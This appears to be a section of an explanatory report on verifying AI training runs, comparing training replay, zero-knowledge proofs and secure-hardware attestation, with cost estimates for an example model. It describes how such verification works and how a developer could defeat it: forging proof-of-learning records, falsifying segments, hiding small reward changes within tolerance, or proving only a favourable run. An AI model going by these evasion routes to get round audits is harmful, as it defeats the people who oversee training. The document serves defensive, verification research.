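Suppose the example model's developer divides pretraining into 1,000 segments of 15 billion tokens and falsifies 50 of them (5%). A verifier who reruns 59 random segments has a 95% chance of finding at least one false one, by the same formula as for sampling grader inputs. Rerunning each segment takes 6.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the check takes about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, which is 5.9% of the original run, or roughly $520,000 of chip time. If only one segment were false, the verifier would miss it 94% of the time, and one segment contains three times as many tokens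 as the entire RL stage.

Shorter segments reduce the computation needed for the check. With 10,000 segments instead of 1,000, 59 reruns take a tenth as much computation, but the developer has to keep ten times as many checkpoints. Restarting a run usually requires each weight and two running averages for it. At four bytes per number, a full checkpoint of the example model takes 840 gigabytes, so 1,000 of them fill 840 terabytes and 10,000 fill 8.4 petabytes. *SciCheck* avoids most of this storage by drawing segments as the run proceeds and letting the researcher delete the other checkpoints after each pass through the data. Developers of language models often make only one pass, so they would need to delete checkpoints on some other schedule, perhaps daily.

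### Why a rerun doesn't match exactly

Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A graphics chip (GPU) splits each large sum among thousands of threads, and different types of chip split it differently. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, compared three types of Nvidia chip, using the same software, data order and random seed. Repeat runs on one type gave identical weights, but runs on different types drifted further apart as training went on.

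The usual remedy is to set a tolerance. The verifier measures how far the rerun ends from the recorded checkpoint and divides this by how far the weights moved during the segment. If the weights moved a distance of 10 and honest reruns end within 0.1 of each other, the honest error is 1%, and the verifier might accept anything up to 2%. A stricter limit risks rejecting honest developers, while a looser one makes cheating easier.

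Srivastava and her colleagues remove the need for a tolerance by controlling the rounding. The trainer and the auditor both calculate with extra digits and round after each layer, which erases most of the differences between their results. Their results can still round differently when they fall almost exactly on a rounding boundary. If one chip gets 2.4999 and another 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The trainer records which way it rounded in these cases, and the auditor rounds the same way.

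This method gave identical weights on all three chips for an image classifier with 23 million parameters and for GPT-2 with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The log for one GPT-2 step took about 20 megabytes, compared with 2.78 gigabytes for the weights. Fewer than one in ten million recorded roundings were needed, so predicting better which ones are needed could make the log much smaller.

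Exact matches also make it easy to settle disputes. If an auditor repeats the whole run and gets a different root, the two parties can compare hashes down the Merkle tree and find the first disagreement among 1,000 checkpoints in about ten comparisons. A judge then needs to rerun only the segment leading to that checkpoint. The auditor's full rerun is the expensive part, at nearly $9 million for the example model even before the cost of the extra precision.

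### Forged records and better tests

Replay began as a way to settle ownership disputes. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed that a model's owner keep checkpoints, the indices of the data in each batch, and signatures of that data. Someone who stole the finished weights wouldn't have these records, and the paper argued that forging them would take at least as much work as training. To save computation, the verifier reran only the largest updates in each pass through the data, where a forger's shortcuts seemed most likely to show. The verifier also checked that the starting weights looked random or came with a proof of their own.

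*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) soon refuted the argument that forgery takes too much computation. It demonstrated forgeries that worked across different verification settings and needed a fraction of the computation of earlier attacks. It concluded that nobody can make the method provably robust without a better theory of how deep learning optimises. Part of the difficulty is that many training histories can end at nearly the same weights, and verification accepts small differences.

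Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set a harder goal, which they called proof-of-training-data. Their verifier should catch a false account of the data even if the developer is willing to spend more on the forgery than on honest training. They require the developer to commit in advance to a random seed that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, so that the developer can't choose a convenient starting point.

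They also found a test that takes little enough compute to run on every segment. A model briefly memorizes the text it was just trained on, so its loss on that text dips below its loss on text it wasn't trained on. Suppose the example model's average loss on unseen text stays at 2.30 around checkpoint 400. Its loss on documents from segment 400 should be about 2.30 at checkpoint 399, fall to perhaps 2.24 at checkpoint 400, and then gradually rise again. If there is no dip at checkpoint 400, the developer probably didn't train on those documents then. The size of the dip also helps estimate how much of the declared data the developer skipped.

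The tests added as little as 1.3% to the compute of the original run, and the dip became clearer as models grew, up to one billion parameters, the largest size Choi and colleagues tried. But the verifier needs access to the data, code and weights. Liu and Sharma (2026) confirmed in *Training Witnesses* that the test is also much better at detecting declared data that the developer left out than undeclared data that it added.

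Their own method, from September 2026, checks training as it happens. Software on the trainer's machines takes a small fingerprint of the weights before and after every update and signs it into a hash chain. It also immediately reruns a random 1% of the updates. Anyone can later check the resulting certificate without repeating the training. On models of up to two billion parameters, the method detected added, removed and substituted data almost every time at the amounts known to matter for poisoning a model. Runs split across several chips took at most 1.19 times as long with the method as without it.

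The practical version relies on an obfuscated program that signs the records on a machine the trainer controls. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't forge the program's behaviour or extract its code. This assumption seems acceptable for the public leaderboard of academic models they have built, but less so for a company with billions of dollars at stake and skilled engineers who can study the program for as long as they like.

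### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the private information it depends on. To prove a training update, the developer publishes commitments to the data and to the weights before and after the update. Software rewrites the update as a very large set of equations, and the proof shows that the developer knows numbers that satisfy them all. The verifier sees only the commitments and the proof.

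Checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Multiplying two square tables, A and B, with 8,192 rows each takes about 550 billion multiplications. To check a claimed answer C, a verifier can pick a random list of numbers r and compare A × (B × r) with C × r, which takes about 200 million multiplications. A wrong answer will almost certainly fail this check. Modern proof systems use more elaborate checks of this kind and add secrecy.

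Proving how a model was trained takes a lot of computation, which the developer has to do. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain why in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. AI chips are built for short, approximate numbers, while the proofs need exact arithmetic on whole numbers up to 256 bits long. The developer also has to account for every intermediate value. For one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model, the proving software allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, and the work fits on one chip only because the software handles one layer at a time.

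Progress has been quick. *zkDL* (2023) introduced what it called the first zero-knowledge proof for deep-learning training, on networks with at most tens of millions of parameters. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) let the developer extend a proof after each update, but Srivastava and colleagues report that it took 22 minutes for a batch of 16 images on a 10-million-parameter network. By 2026, VeriLoRA could prove a fine-tuning step on models of 3 to 13 billion parameters in two to four minutes, according to Xia and colleagues. In this kind of fine-tuning, the developer trains only a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. Even so, the proof takes about 1,000 times as long as the step.

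At that rate, a proof of the example model's pretraining would take its 8,000 chips 63 years. It would probably take even longer, because pretraining changes every weight.

A developer can use these proofs without revealing its training data, but it normally has to reveal its training procedure. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) keeps the training examples and intermediate calculations secret and publishes hashes of the starting weights, final weights and data. But the verifier normally has to know which procedure the proof is about. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that this makes the procedure public, even though it is often a trade secret.

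*zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves that a committed checkpoint reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor chooses, which avoids the computation needed to follow every training step. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the main operations of one test take 131 seconds to prove, however long the training took. The hospital software company could use such a proof to confirm a published score without receiving the weights, but it wouldn't learn how the developer achieved that score.

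### A blueprint for frontier pretraining

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) argues that the enormous overhead of zero-knowledge verification comes from trying to prove everything. In the proposed design, the developer commits to a private specification of the model and, during training, to hashes of selected intermediate results. Devices on the network cables independently record what the machines send one another. An auditor later picks a training step and some random entries in its tables of numbers, and the developer proves in zero knowledge that those entries are right. If a deviation affects 1% of the entries, checking 4,605 of them would miss it with a probability of about 10⁻²⁰.

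The proof covers the rounded numbers the chips produced. The specification stays secret, so outsiders could infer little beyond the number of layers and the rough size. The developer could also commit in advance to a compute limit, such as the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and each proof would confirm that the running total was still below it.

The paper estimates that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model like Meta's largest Llama 3, and that a working prototype is about three years away. The largest part of the added cost comes from making the chips give exactly repeatable results, which slowed a 7-billion-parameter model on eight chips by 1.6% to 8.2%. The three-year estimate looks optimistic, because nobody has built the whole system and the paper lists 13 unsolved problems. The riskiest is producing a zero-knowledge proof of a language model's full weight update in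 the arithmetic chips really use, which nobody has done even for a model with a million parameters.

Faulty chips are another problem. The paper cites rates of one silent error per 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours, so the example model's 4.4 million chip-hours would contain 44 to 440 wrong results. Any one of these could make an honest developer fail an exact check, and a dishonest developer could claim that a deliberate change was a chip error.

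### Attestation by secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed-off area called a trusted execution environment. The hardware encrypts the program's memory so that even the machine's owner can't read or alter it. At launch, it also hashes the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. This is called attestation. A verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the code the developer claims to have run.

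This used to be of little use for AI because only CPUs offered it, and they are far too slow for large models. Nvidia's recent chips extend the protection to the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a setup that also encrypts the links between chips in a machine, and *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes how to place several GPUs in one protected virtual machine. *PAL\*M* (2026) uses attestation to establish properties of large generative models. For older GPUs, *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) runs a small trusted program on a secure processor, which checks random samples of the GPU's work by replaying them on the spot.

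A signature from the hardware is stronger evidence of how a model was trained than one from the developer. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists details that a developer can sign and tie to a model's hash, including the training scripts, data versions, learning rate and a checksum of the logs. If the developer signs them itself, the signature shows customers who made the claim and which model it concerns, but not whether the claim is true.

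Suppose the example model's developer had run its graders in protected machines and registered the hash of grader version 212 before the run. When an engineer switched on the language check at episode 412,001, the hash of the newly launched software would not have matched the registered one, and anyone comparing the two would have noticed that day. This works only if the hash covers the settings as well as the program. Someone would also need to have read version 212, because a matching hash doesn't show whether the code hides the reasoning from the graders.

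Srivastava and colleagues point out that training in this protected mode is somewhat slower. It is unclear how much slower it would be on 8,000 chips, because a run of that size moves a lot of data between machines.

The verifier has to trust the manufacturer and the physical security of every chip. Srivastava and colleagues warn that all guarantees are lost if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one GPU. Here the suspected attacker owns thousands of GPUs and keeps them in its own building. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the security problems as severe and notes that some existing chips might need replacing. Governments that distrust each other would also have to agree on a chip maker.

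### Extending the methods to reinforcement learning

Pretraining data exists before the run starts, but in RL the model generates training data during the run, so a verifier has to check that text too. If small rounding differences changed one token in 100,000, about 5% of the example model's 5,000-token episodes would diverge somewhere in a rerun. The rest of each of those episodes could then be completely different and earn a different score. The verifier therefore needs either an exactly repeatable run or a record of every episode.

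Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave RL out of their basic design but list what an extension would need. The developer would have to commit to the random seeds for sampling, to any frozen model that the algorithm uses for comparison, and to the reward. A reward that is a fixed program can go straight into the specification, but a trained reward model needs its own proof of training. They suggest starting with mathematics and code, where programs can do the grading. That would cover 90% of the example model's episodes.

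Another check would answer the question about the graders with very little computing power and no new cryptography. During the run, the developer commits to a hash of each episode and its score. Afterwards, the verifier runs grader version 212 on the answers from a random sample of episodes and compares the results with the recorded scores. Some wouldn't match in the faulty stretch, because the language check altered some rewards there.

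A developer could cheat by recording the scores that version 212 would have given while training on different scores. To rule this out, the verifier must also rerun the weight updates. For the example model, repeating the entire RL stage takes 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than half the compute of one pretraining segment. An RL stage of ten trillion tokens would take 2,000 times as much compute as this one, so the verifier would have to rerun a sample of it instead.

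Tolerances are more of a problem in RL than in pretraining. A small, undisclosed bonus for keeping to one language might change the weights by less than the verifier allows for hardware differences, so the rerun would pass. Secure hardware avoids this problem, but an RL run uses separate programs to generate attempts, execute code, grade it and update the weights. An attestation that covers only the program updating the weights doesn't establish what the graders received.

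### How the methods compare

| | Replay | Zero-knowledge proof | Secure hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | The verifier usually sees code, data and weights | Hides data and weights; the procedure is usually public | Can show outsiders only hashes, but someone must read the code |
| Added cost | 1.3% of compute for memory tests; 5.9% to rerun 59 of 1,000 segments; up to 19% more time for checks during the run | About 1,000 times the cost of a fine-tuning step; 2–10% in an unbuilt design | Some loss of speed; amount unclear for large training runs |
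| Largest scale shown | Training a model with 2 billion parameters | One fine-tuning step on a model with 13 billion | Several GPUs in one protected machine |
| What the verifier must trust | The commitments, the tolerance and, in some versions, software on the developer's machine | The cryptography and the translation of training into equations | The chip maker and the security of every chip |
| Readiness for a frontier run with RL | Score checks are feasible now; replay of the whole process is not | Furthest away | The parts exist, but nobody has shown them working together at this scale |

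Replay's lack of secrecy may be the easiest of these weaknesses to fix. The verifier could work in a data centre that both sides trust, without being able to take anything out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that such reruns were one to five years away. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes the same approach, using network taps to collect the evidence and isolated rooms to rerun random samples. It defers the use of zero-knowledge proofs until they mature.

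A developer can commit to its training records before better verification tools exist. If it publishes the root of a Merkle tree every day and keeps the underlying files, a verifier with better tools could examine the run years later. The developer can't make those commitments after the run has finished.

### Reasons, judgement and unreported runs

Even a perfect proof covers only the computation that the developer declares. In entry D-047, the company gave catching cheating as its reason for hiding the chain of thought from graders. A published hash could show that the company wrote this eleven days before the run, but not that it was the real reason, which might have been that grading long reasoning cost too much. A proof also wouldn't show that the decision was wise. The committee relied on two small experiments with one run per setting, and replaying the big run exactly wouldn't strengthen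 that evidence.

Unreported runs are a more practical worry. The developer says it didn't train the example model on another model's outputs. A proof could confirm that it fine-tuned on a particular file of 600,000 answers, identified by its hash, but not that people wrote the answers. Jia and colleagues require a model that starts from another model's weights to come with that model's proof, but text has no such record of its origin. A developer could also train the model ten times and prove only the run whose record looks best.

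Baker and colleagues therefore treat undeclared computing as a separate problem, which requires a verifier to account for all of a company's chips. A company with 20,000 chips has 7.3 million chip-days a year. The example model's pretraining uses 184,000 (2.5%), and the verifier would need to know what the chips did the rest of the time. Baker and colleagues suggest security features in the chips, network taps and sensors such as power meters, backed by interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence work. They expect developers to be able to get around the technical measures until research has advanced considerably, but the measures that depend on people could start with little preparation.

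*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes a narrower check on the remaining chips. Answering customers' questions splits naturally into separate compartments, while frontier training doesn't, so a data centre could show that its other work was compartmentalised without revealing what that work was. This might rule out a second large training run but not a hidden teacher model, because writing 600,000 example answers is the same kind of work as serving customers. At 1,000 tokens each, a 70-billion-parameter teacher could write them all in well under a thousand chip-hours.
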